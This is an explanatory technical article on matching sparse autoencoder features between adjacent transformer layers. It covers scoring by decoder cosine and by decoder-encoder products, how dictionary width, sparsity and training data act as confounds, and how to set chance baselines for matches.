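# Matching sparse autoencoder features between adjacent transformer layers

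## What it means to match features between two layers

A large language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers usually study its internals one layer at a time. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a layer's internal state into thousands of separate features. Many of these have a meaning that a person can name, such as the word "panic", places in the Baltic region, or phone numbers. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so feature numbers don't correspond across layers. For example, feature 3,465 at layer 4 is probably unrelated to feature 3,465 at layer 5. Feature matching means finding which features of one SAE correspond to which features of another, most often between two neighbouring layers.

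### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of d numbers for each token. Every layer then updates that vector with two blocks: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token alone. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one computes an output and adds it on:

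$$h^{(t+1)} = h^{(t)} + a^{(t)} + m^{(t)}$$

Here h⁽ᵗ⁾ is the state entering layer t, a⁽ᵗ⁾ is the attention output and m⁽ᵗ⁾ is the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it, and later work builds on that description.

We can expect matches because each block adds its output to the residual stream. If layer 5 writes a direction v into the stream, layer 6 starts with v already present, and v remains at the end of layer 6 unless one of its blocks writes something that cancels it. Models also seem to use the stream to pass features between layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them.

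Features usually persist from one layer to the next, but not always. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer at once. They expected its features to switch on at a token and stay on through the later layers. Over a whole body of text, each feature's activity was spread across layers, but the variance of that spread was about a hundred times smaller on any single token. A feature that is active at many layers across a text may therefore be active at only a few of them on a given token. In larger models, features were active at more layers, which is consistent with the greater similarity between neighbouring layers' activations in those models.

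### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The d numbers in a residual stream vector do not each have a single meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Researchers have since released SAEs for every layer of much bigger models.

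An SAE has one hidden layer and two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The vector z has F entries, one per feature. F is the width of the SAE, and the full set of features is its dictionary. Feature i corresponds to row i of the encoder matrix W_enc, one entry of the bias b_enc, and column i of the decoder matrix W_dec. To detect feature i, the encoder takes the dot product of the feature's row with h and adds the bias, which gives the pre-activation. The function σ sets most pre-activations to zero, and its output is the feature's activation. The decoder multiplies each feature's column by its activation, sums the results and adds b_dec to produce the reconstruction ĥ. Training pushes ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero.

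Two choices of σ dominate the matching literature. JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold θᵢ:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(x)_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } x_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 2, JumpReLU sets a pre-activation of 1.9 to 0 and leaves one of 2.1 unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero instead of using thresholds, so the experimenter fixes the number of active features in advance. Under JumpReLU that number varies from token to token, and its average is called L0.

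*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) studies Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with a 2,304-dimensional residual stream, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) lists L0 values for SAEs of that width on the same model. They range from 59 at layer 3 to 141 at layer 2, so fewer than one feature in a hundred is active on an average token.

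### Why the numbering carries no information

Reordering the features of a trained SAE doesn't change what it computes, as long as each feature's encoder row, bias entry, threshold and decoder column move together, because the decoder sums over the features. Training doesn't favour any of the F! possible orders of F features, so the resulting order depends on the random starting weights. When Balagansky and colleagues nevertheless paired features by index across neighbouring Gemma layers, the paired weights were far apart for every part of the SAE.

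Two training runs learn different features as well as ordering them differently, so reordering one dictionary can't match it perfectly to the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. With dictionaries of 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing when another run contained a decoder column with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two figures come from different models, widths and parts of the network, and they don't measure quite the same thing, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Both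 results complicate matching across layers, because a feature at layer 7 with no partner at layer 8 might also have had no partner in a second dictionary for layer 7. In that case, the missing match is a result of SAE training and not a fact about the model.

### Three things a match can mean

In this section, the upstream feature is the one at the earlier layer and the downstream feature is the one at the later layer. People who say the two "match" may mean any of three relations.

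One way features in two layers can match is by writing in the same direction, so that their decoder columns have a cosine similarity near 1. This criterion is data-free because it needs only the SAE weights. Another is that both features fire on the same tokens, a data-based criterion that requires running text through the model and recording activations. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and computed, among other measures, the Pearson correlation between every upstream and every downstream feature.

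The remaining relation is causal. The upstream feature is part of why the downstream one fires, so ablating the upstream feature (removing its contribution during a forward pass) weakens the downstream one or turns it off. The weights give only a rough indication of this relation. The dot product of an upstream decoder column with a downstream encoder row is the amount by which the upstream feature would raise the downstream feature's pre-activation if the stream carried it forward unchanged. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use a matrix of these products. They note that it summarises potential linear coupling, not an exact causal contribution, because it leaves out the biases and the rule that selects active features. With two ordinary SAEs, it also leaves out everything that attention and the MLP do in between.

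All of these relations hold in the simplest case, where a layer leaves direction v unchanged, both SAEs have learned v as a feature, both features fire wherever v is strong, and removing v before the layer also removes it after the layer. If any of these conditions fails, the relations no longer all hold.

Two features can have the same decoder direction but fire on different tokens. Suppose both encoders read direction v with strength 3 on some token, but the upstream feature's threshold is 1 and the downstream feature's is 5. Only the upstream feature fires, even though their decoder columns are identical. Features can also fire on the same tokens but have different directions. This happens when an MLP reads v and writes a new direction w on exactly the same tokens. If the downstream SAE has a feature for w, its correlation with the upstream feature is close to 1, but their cosine similarity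 may be close to 0.

Two features can also fire together without any causal link, since they may respond to the same word through unrelated mechanisms. Balcells and colleagues ablated a sample of upstream features and found that the effect on the downstream feature grew with the correlation between the two, but only weakly. They point out that ablation can miss a real cause when two upstream features are each enough to trigger a downstream one, because removing either alone changes nothing.

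Finally, one feature can help cause another without the two representing the same thing. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) discusses a model completing a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas and Texas help produce the answer "Austin", but Dallas and Austin are not the same feature at two depths.

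Cao and colleagues also measured how much the choice matters. They sampled 100 feature pairs for each method and asked a language model whether separately written descriptions of the two features were similar. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, with SAEs on the residual stream, it judged 66% of pairs similar when they were matched by decoder cosine similarity. The figure was 68% for their own method, which compares the contexts in which features fire, and under 9% for attribution patching, which picks the upstream feature with the largest estimated effect on the downstream one. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs on the MLP output, cosine similarity scored only 20%, while the context-based method scored 59%. This is roughly what we would expect from the residual stream argument, because an MLP's output is only what one layer adds, so there is no running sum to carry a direction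 from one MLP to the next. The model and the type of SAE also changed, though, so the move to MLP outputs may not explain the whole difference. The test also favors methods based on firing, because the descriptions were based on the tokens on which each feature fires.

Researchers disagree about how well the similarity between two residual stream features' directions indicates that they fire together. Laptev and colleagues found cosine similarity a good proxy for shared activation in Gemma 2 2B. Balcells and colleagues tried it early in their work on GPT-2 small, but dropped it after unpromising results. They worried, among other things, that the layout of the residual stream may shift gradually with depth, so that a feature with the same meaning has a slightly different direction a few layers later.

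### What can happen to a feature

Whichever relation one picks, a feature can end up in one of four situations:

- It has one partner. Balcells and colleagues followed a feature for panic and fear from layer 0 to layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at every step.
- It has several partners, as when a general feature splits into narrower ones. In the same model, a layer 2 feature fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a feature at layer 4 has specialised in the courtroom sense.
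- It shares a partner with other features. Two layer 1 features, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names with a focus on Estonia, both fire almost every time that a layer 2 feature for Estonia does.
- It has none. An upstream feature without a partner has disappeared, and a downstream feature without one is new.

How a method searches partly determines which of these it can report. Forward matching looks for a downstream partner for each upstream feature, and backward matching looks for an upstream partner for each downstream feature. The two can give different results. If three upstream features merge into one, forward matching finds the merger, while a backward search for the single best partner returns one of the three and misses the others. Permutation matching pairs all the features at the two layers one-to-one, so it can't represent a split or a merger, and it assigns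 a partner even to features that have no real one. Balagansky and colleagues, who use it, acknowledge that some features do not fit a one-to-one scheme.

Whether a feature has no match therefore always depends on the cut-off. Balcells and colleagues used a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and classed more than half of the features at each layer of GPT-2 small as appearing or disappearing, and up to 80% at the later layers. They chose 0.95 by looking at pairs of features and judging whether their descriptions meant the same thing. This is a sensible method, but a lower cut-off would have classed many of the disappearing features as surviving.

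### What people use matches for

The most obvious use of matching is to trace a feature through the layers. Laptev and colleagues started from a particle physics feature at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B and chained matches backward. In the first six layers, the matched features were about experiments and particle physics in general. At layer 7, an MLP feature about datasets and measurement joined the chain.

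Matching also helps to find where features begin. Laptev and colleagues compare a residual stream feature with its closest matches in the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. If the feature closely resembles one in the MLP output but none in the previous residual stream, it is probably new at that layer, and the MLP probably produced it.

Matching features can also help check their labels. In public collections of SAEs, a language model writes a short label for each feature, and some of the labels are wrong. Balcells and colleagues found a layer 0 feature labelled as a geographical location, perhaps a country or region. Its match in layer 1, with a correlation of 0.99, was labelled as the term "ria". The top-activating tokens showed that both features detect the string "ria", so the geographical label was wrong. Researchers also use matches to steer a model's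 output at several layers at once and to group the features in large circuit diagrams.

### The order of work

Every method follows roughly the same order. Researchers first choose two comparable dictionaries, then score every pair of features. For two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features each, that means about 600 million scores. They turn these scores into matches by taking the best partner for each feature, keeping every pair above a cut-off, or solving for the best one-to-one assignment. Before solving for the assignment, Balagansky and colleagues rescale the weights by the activation thresholds, a step they call parameter folding. The next step is to handle features that split, merge or have no partner, which is where methods differ most. Finally, researchers test the matches on evidence not used to make them, for instance by ablating an upstream feature and observing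 its supposed partner.

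## Choosing and preparing the two dictionaries

Matching features between two layers requires an SAE for each layer. The two SAEs may differ in ways unrelated to the model, such as their width, sparsity or training text. Any of these differences can lower the match rate even if a feature passes unchanged from one layer to the next, and no scoring method can fully correct for them.

### Public suites

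Most researchers use ready-made SAEs because training a full set takes a lot of compute. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) list matching features across adjacent layers among the open problems they hoped the collection would help with. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar collection of 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

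| Suite and model | Sites | Widths available at every layer | Widths available at some layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 16K and 65K | Residual stream only: 32K to 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 16K and 131K | Residual stream only: 32K to 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
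| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | Residual stream | None | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 32K and 128K | None |

The 27B dictionaries and the million-feature dictionaries can't be used to match adjacent layers, because neither set covers two layers in a row. Both suites also include transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input.

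Google has since released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as a combination of SAEs and transcoders. Anyone using it to match features should first check that both layers have an SAE of the same width at the same site.

### Site and scale

Decoder columns can be compared by cosine similarity only if they have the same number of entries. Gemma Scope's residual and MLP dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B use vectors of 2,304 entries, the size of the residual stream. Its attention dictionaries are trained on the concatenated outputs of the attention heads, which have 2,048 entries, before the final linear map converts them into a residual stream vector. Laptev and colleagues point out that their direction-based method therefore can't be applied to the attention dictionaries.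 Multiplying each attention column by the final linear map would give a 2,304-entry direction, but only an approximate one, because Gemma 2 normalises the attention output before adding it to the stream.

Laptev and colleagues instead trained new SAEs on the attention output just before it joins the residual stream. They found that few residual stream features had an active match in the attention output, but warned that this might be due to their SAE training rather than to Gemma. Llama Scope's attention SAEs, which already use the attention output, showed a somewhat similar pattern, so the new SAEs' training is probably not the whole explanation.

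Vectors with the same number of dimensions aren't always comparable. For example, a transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input and its decoder predicts the MLP's output, so its decoder columns can be compared with those of an SAE trained on MLP outputs, but its encoder rows can't.

According to Lieberum and colleagues, raw activation sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Both suites therefore normalise activations during training, then rescale the finished SAE to work on raw activations. A researcher using an SAE from another source should check that it has been rescaled, because otherwise the thresholds at the two layers are in different units.

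Decoder columns should also have length 1, so that a dot product measures only direction. He and colleagues let the lengths vary during training and correct them afterwards. For feature i, with decoder column dᵢ, encoder row wᵢ and encoder bias bᵢ, the correction is:

$$d_i \leftarrow \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \lVert d_i \rVert\, w_i, \qquad b_i \leftarrow \lVert d_i \rVert\, b_i$$

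A feature with a decoder column of length 2 and an activation of 3 contributes a vector of length 6. Rescaling the column to length 1 and doubling the activation to 6 leaves the contribution unchanged. If the SAE has a threshold for each feature, each threshold must also be multiplied by the original length of its column. Gemma Scope learns one threshold per feature, but Llama Scope ends up with a single threshold for the whole dictionary, so folding thresholds into the weights rescales all of its features equally.

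### Width

Permutation matching is one-to-one, so it needs two dictionaries of the same width. Methods that match each feature to its best partner work with any widths, but the widths affect how many splits and mergers appear. Suppose the upstream dictionary has 16,384 features and the downstream one has 65,536. If every downstream feature is matched to its closest upstream partner, each upstream feature has four downstream partners on average, even if the layer between them does nothing. With the widths reversed, matching every upstream feature to its closest downstream partner makes features appear to merge.

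An experiment on GPT-2 small shows this effect within a single layer. One researcher trained 73 SAEs, mostly at layer 8, to see which training choices changed the features most. A feature counted as shared if its decoder column had a cosine similarity above a fixed cut-off with a column in the other SAE. Two of the dictionaries compared had 3,072 and 12,288 features, and both used web text. In the narrow dictionary, 89% of features had a match in the wide one, but only 26% of the wide dictionary's features had a match in the narrow one. Since about 2,740 narrow features matched about 3,140 wide ones, some narrow features must have matched several wide ones. Both SAEs read the same activations, so the layer's computation can't be the cause of the mismatch.

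Lieberum and colleagues warn that a wide SAE may use some of its extra features to learn frequent combinations of features it already has, rather than new concepts. Gemma Scope includes both 16K and 65K dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, so a researcher can match the two at the same layer to count the feature splits that width alone produces, then subtract that count before attributing any splits to the next layer.

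### Sparsity

Balagansky and colleagues tested how L0 affects matching at layers 20 and 21 of Gemma 2, using SAEs at five sparsity levels. They encoded the state at one layer, used the matches to convert its active features into features of the next layer, and decoded the result with the next layer's SAE. This predicts the next state without running the layer in between. The explained variance of the prediction peaked at an L0 of about 70. With fewer active features, the SAEs may not capture enough of the state. With more than 100, matching all the features correctly becomes harder, and wrong matches add noise.

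Comparison methods that used SAE reconstructions without matching had no such peak, which supports this explanation. However, the damage to the model's next-word predictions kept shrinking as L0 rose, so the best L0 depends on the measure used. The experiment covered only one pair of layers, so 70 is a starting point for this model rather than a general rule.

The two SAEs should also have similar L0 values. In the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used for most of their work, L0 jumps from 59 at layer 3 to 125 at layer 4, then falls to 68 at layer 5. With one-to-one matching, at least 66 of the active layer 4 features on an average token have no active partner in layer 3, however good the assignment is.

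Matching was poor in the early layers, where a language model that compared descriptions of the matched features judged almost none to have the same meaning. The number began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blamed the SAEs' uneven L0 values. Explained variance improved significantly when they chose SAEs with the most similar L0 at each layer, but they kept the uneven set for their other experiments, for consistency.

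Uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation, though. From layer 5 to layer 9, L0 stays between 68 and 73, yet few matches there received the "same meaning" label. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early features may have several unrelated meanings, which makes short descriptions of them unreliable. Early matches may also be worse because early-layer features are less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the share of features that almost never reappear under a different seed generally falls with depth.

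A higher L0 also makes the dictionary less reproducible. In TopK SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 62% of features reappeared in at least 95% of other training runs when k was 32, but 50% did when k was 80. A denser SAE reconstructs the activations better, but fewer of its features are likely to have a stable counterpart in any other dictionary.

### Training text

The SAEs for neighbouring layers in a public suite are trained on the same kind of text. Differences in training text become a problem when a researcher combines SAEs from different sources or trains a new one to fill a gap in a suite. For example, outside researchers can't exactly reproduce Gemma Scope's training text because it is proprietary.

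The GPT-2 small experiment measured how much this matters. The baseline SAEs had 12,288 features with k set to 16. Two SAEs that differed only in their seed shared about 55% of their features, but changing the dataset reduced the overlap much further:

| Training text of the two SAEs | Shared features |
|---|---|
| The Pile and RedPajama (two broad text collections) | 29% |
| OpenWebText (web pages) and RedPajama | 24% |
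| OpenWebText and TinyStories (simple short stories) | 15% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

These figures may be slightly too high, because several features in one SAE could match the same feature in the other. The study also covered only one small model. Still, changing the dataset altered the features far more than changing the seed did. The SAEs reconstructed activations from each other's datasets reasonably well despite these differences, so good reconstruction on new text is poor evidence that two SAEs have the same features.

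The amount of training text also affects how many features match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched encoder rows and decoder columns separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens.

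Even at 5 million tokens, when only 2% of features passed the similarity test, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of features. The two matchings can therefore agree on a weak match. In one pair of moderate similarity that both matchings chose, one feature was about medical topics and the other about mathematical expressions and code.

Training on more text does not remove the differences entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features under certain conditions, including that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features.

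Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset that shows what happens when this condition fails. They defined 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each SAE learned a different set.

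### A same-layer control

Two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds learn partly different features, so some features would go unmatched between layers because of training alone. Matching two such SAEs in the same way as the two layers gives an estimate of the practical ceiling on the match rate. Paulo and Belrose did this with 32,768-feature SAEs on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model, and found that 42% of the features were shared under the same strict test that Ghosh and colleagues used. With a ceiling of 42%, a match rate of 35% between two layers would be close to the maximum, although on its own it would suggest that most features had disappeared. The ceiling depends on the model, the layer, and the width and type of SAE, so it has to be measured with SAEs like those being compared.

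This ceiling may be too low for Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the suite began with the same random seed, and they argue that the good matches Balagansky and colleagues found probably depend on this. A shared starting point could make two dictionaries resemble each other more than separate seeds would. Pairing Gemma Scope features by number gave poor matches, which is some evidence against this, because features that stayed close to their starting weights should have kept their numbers. But an average over all the features could hide a minority that kept theirs.

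In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of features, this is very unlikely unless the two training runs began from the same weights. A simple way to check Gemma Scope for shared initial weights would be to count how many matched pairs have the same index. A proper control would require training at least one more SAE at the layer with a new seed, the same width, a similar L0 and text as close as possible to the original.

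## Matching by the direction of decoder vectors

Pairing features by the direction of their decoder columns takes the least computation of any matching method and requires only the two decoder matrices. Laptev and colleagues based their method on this comparison.

### From two matrices to a list of partners

In Gemma Scope's 16K dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, each decoder matrix has 2,304 rows and 16,384 columns. Matching layer A to layer B takes four steps:

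1. Divide every column by its length, so that the dot product of two columns is the cosine of the angle between them.
2. Multiply the transposed matrix of layer A by the matrix of layer B. Entry (i, j) of the product is the cosine between feature i at A and feature j at B.
3. In each row, keep the largest cosine (top-1) or the k largest (top-k), along with the column numbers.
4. Drop the pairs whose cosine is below a cut-off.

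Laptev and colleagues write the top-1 rule as follows, where f is the unit-length decoder column of one feature at layer A and j is the number of its partner at layer B:

$$j = \arg\max_k \left( f \cdot W_{dec,\,:,k}^{(B)} \right)$$

For more than one partner they use a table T of zeros and ones:

$$T^{(A \to B)} = \mathbb{I}_{x>0}\left( \text{top}_k \left( W_{dec}^{(A)\top} W_{dec}^{(B)} \right) \right)$$

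The top-k operator sets all but the k largest cosines to zero, and the indicator turns the remaining positive ones into 1. Negative cosines therefore never count as matches. This is the right choice because SAE activations are normally positive, so a feature with the opposite decoder column pushes the residual stream the opposite way. Ranking by absolute value would match features that have opposite effects.

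The full product has 16,384² entries, or about 268 million, and takes 1.07 GB in 32-bit numbers. That fits on most GPUs, but the size grows with the square of the dictionary width. Two 65K dictionaries need 17 GB, and two of Llama Scope's 128K dictionaries need about 69 GB. Computing the matrix in chunks avoids storing it all at once. A block of 1,024 columns from layer A, multiplied by the whole dictionary of layer B, takes 67 MB. The program keeps the k highest cosines for each feature and discards the block before computing the next. With k = 5, the 81,920 cosines and their column numbers left after 16 blocks take less than a megabyte.

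The top-1 rule can match two features to the same partner, which a one-to-one assignment does not allow. The two rules usually give similar results for features with a close counterpart. Paulo and Belrose compared them on SAEs that differed only in their seed and found that most features had the same cosine under both. The share of features above their cut-off of 0.7 hardly changed.

The same cut-off appears in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which also compares seeds rather than layers. A feature counts as stable if its top-1 partner in every other training run has a cosine of at least 0.7, and as unstable if no other run contains such a partner. The same test can be applied to two layers without change. However, a cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard, since it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and projecting one decoder vector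 onto the other recovers only about half of its squared length.

### Why the search runs backward

Forward and backward matching use the same matrix of cosines. If the rows are upstream features and the columns are downstream features, a forward search takes the largest entry in each row and a backward search takes the largest entry in each column. Running both searches adds almost no computation, but Laptev and colleagues prefer the backward search because they want to know where a feature came from.

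A forward search finds the closest downstream feature for each upstream feature, so it will probably leave out a feature that first appears in the downstream layer. It can also leave out an old feature if a similar neighbour is slightly closer every time, so being left out doesn't show that a feature is new. A backward search finds the closest upstream feature for each downstream feature. If the cosine similarity between the two is low, the downstream feature probably did not exist one layer earlier.

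In one example, Laptev and colleagues traced a feature backward from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature responds to mentions of London, but other researchers had noticed that amplifying it strongly made the model write about fashion and design, which its label does not explain. Its matches in the first half of the model were about fashion. This fits the odd behaviour, but it is a single case, and Laptev and colleagues already knew what they needed to explain.

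### Why decoder columns rather than encoder rows

Each feature also has an encoder row, which would be just as easy to compare. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the decoder column is the feature's contribution to the reconstruction, while training shapes the encoder row to extract the feature's strength with as little interference as possible from overlapping features. An encoder row therefore depends on the feature's neighbours as well as on the feature itself.

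For example, suppose an SAE trained on two-dimensional activations has one feature with decoder column (1, 0) and another with (0.8, 0.6). To measure the strength of the (1, 0) feature without any contribution from the other, the encoder row must be (1, −4/3), because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and its dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is 0. The cosine between this encoder row and its own decoder column is 0.6. If the next layer's SAE has the same (1, 0) feature but its neighbour is (0.8, −0.6), the encoder row becomes (1, 4/3). The cosine between the two encoder rows is then −0.28, even though the cosine between the two decoder columns is 1.

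Real SAEs have thousands of overlapping features and can't cancel them all exactly, so the effect is usually milder. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) report that encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned in the Gemma 2 SAEs, but they still treat a feature as the pair of vectors because the encoder reads from the stream and the decoder writes to it. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they find that many encoder rows point towards groups of related input tokens, but hardly any decoder columns point towards such groups among the output tokens. By the last layer the pattern has reversed, and over half of the decoder columns pass their test. Decoder matching in Llama's early layers therefore compares the half of the feature that is harder to interpret and leaves out the other half.

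*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses decoder cosine similarity because it takes less compute than comparing activations and reflects a feature's effect on the reconstruction. Between GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, decoder cosine and activation similarity had a coefficient of determination of 0.87 among pairs with a cosine above 0.5. This is good evidence that features with similar decoder vectors fire similarly when two SAEs read the same activations, but it doesn't cover SAEs trained on different layers.

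Matching a feature by its decoder column sometimes gives a different partner than matching it by its encoder row. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on medical text at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models and compared them with the Gemma Scope SAEs. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity, separately on the decoder columns and the encoder rows. Most features with a high decoder cosine also had a high encoder cosine, but a smaller group had different partners in the two assignments. Since both SAEs read the same layer, these disagreements come from the SAEs, not from changes between layers. A comparison across layers will contain some of the same noise.

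Paulo and Belrose saw a similar pattern between seeds, and found that where the encoder and decoder assignments disagreed, the cosine similarity was usually low in both. Matching the encoder rows as well is therefore an easy way to flag doubtful pairs.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both assignments can pair a feature with the same poor match. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the two assignments coincide for SAEs at the same layer. The proof does not apply to SAEs at different layers, because they are trained on different activations.

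### What the next layer's encoder would read

The other score from the weights is the decoder-to-encoder product that Kaneko and colleagues use. Their matrix is

$$M^{(t)} = W_{enc}^{(t+1)}\, W_{dec}^{(t)}$$

Entry M_ji is the dot product of downstream encoder row j with upstream decoder column i. To see exactly what it captures, write the state entering layer t as the upstream SAE's reconstruction plus an error ε, then add the attention output a and the MLP output m. The pre-activation p_j of downstream feature j is then

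$$p_j = \sum_i M_{ji}\, z_i \;+\; w_j \cdot \left( b_{dec}^{(t)} + \varepsilon + a + m \right) \;+\; b_j$$

where z_i is the activation of upstream feature i, w_j is the downstream encoder row and b_j is its bias. The matrix M supplies only the coefficients of the sum. Besides the biases and the layer's own outputs, it omits the SAE's error and the activations z, so it doesn't show which upstream features are active on a token or how strongly. Finally, p_j still has to exceed the threshold θ_j, or survive the TopK selection, before the downstream feature fires.

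Suppose M_ji is 0.9 and the upstream feature has an activation of 10, so it adds 9 to the downstream feature's pre-activation. With a bias of −2 and no other contributions, the pre-activation is 7, and the downstream feature fires if its threshold is 5. If the MLP's output also contributes −3 along the encoder row, the pre-activation is 4 and the feature stays off, even though M_ji is still 0.9.

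If every downstream encoder row equalled its decoder column, M would be the transpose of the cosine matrix. For SAEs whose encoder and decoder vectors are well aligned, such as Gemma Scope's, the two scores should often give the same matches. But encoder rows generally don't have length 1. A downstream feature with a long encoder row gets large entries throughout its row of M, and may appear to be the best successor of many unrelated features. Dividing each encoder row by its length removes this bias. Dividing by the feature's threshold instead expresses the coupling as a fraction of what the feature needs to fire.

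The product is more useful than a decoder cosine when the downstream dictionary is a transcoder, whose encoder reads the MLP's input. If the MLP converts an upstream feature into something else, the feature may not be close to any of the transcoder's decoder columns, but it can still have a large product with one of the encoder rows. Laptev and colleagues credit earlier transcoder work with using the product to trace computations through MLPs.

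Kaneko and colleagues also measured how concentrated this coupling is. They trained ordinary SAEs with 16 features per residual dimension, which gives 36,864 features for Gemma 2 2B. For each upstream feature, they summed the absolute values in its column of M and calculated the share from the five largest. This share averaged 24% for Gemma 2 2B and 21% for GPT-2 small. If the coupling were spread evenly, five of 36,864 features would account for about 0.01%. The weights are therefore far from random, but matching each feature only to its strongest downstream feature still leaves out most of the coupling.

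### How high a cosine chance produces

The top-1 rule returns a match for every feature, even if no real one exists. In the particle physics chain that Laptev and colleagues traced back through Gemma 2 2B, the match at layer 0 is a feature whose label describes neglect or care in family relationships, though the label may be wrong.

Chance alone gives a best cosine above zero. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 2,304, that is 1/48, or about 0.02. The largest of F such cosines is roughly √(2 ln F) standard deviations above zero:

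$$\max_k \cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 9.70}{2304}} \approx 0.09$$

for F = 16,384. The formula slightly overestimates the average, which is closer to 0.08. Width makes little difference because F enters only through its logarithm, and 65,536 features give 0.10. The number of dimensions matters more. For GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions and 24,576 features, the value is 0.16, so the same cosine is weaker evidence in a small model than in a large one.

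The true baseline is higher than 0.09 because decoder columns don't point evenly in all directions, as this calculation assumes. Residual stream activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the columns of SAEs trained on them concentrate along those directions. If the columns occupied the equivalent of 230 dimensions instead of 2,304, the expected best cosine would rise to about 0.29. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline for the dictionaries they are matching.

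One way to set a threshold for matches is to calculate the mean and covariance of the downstream decoder columns, draw several thousand random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance, and scale each to length 1. These vectors follow the overall shape of the dictionary without corresponding to any particular feature. Their best cosines with the real upstream columns show what values to expect when there is no true match. If 99% of them are below 0.25, for example, a best cosine of 0.2 should count as no match.

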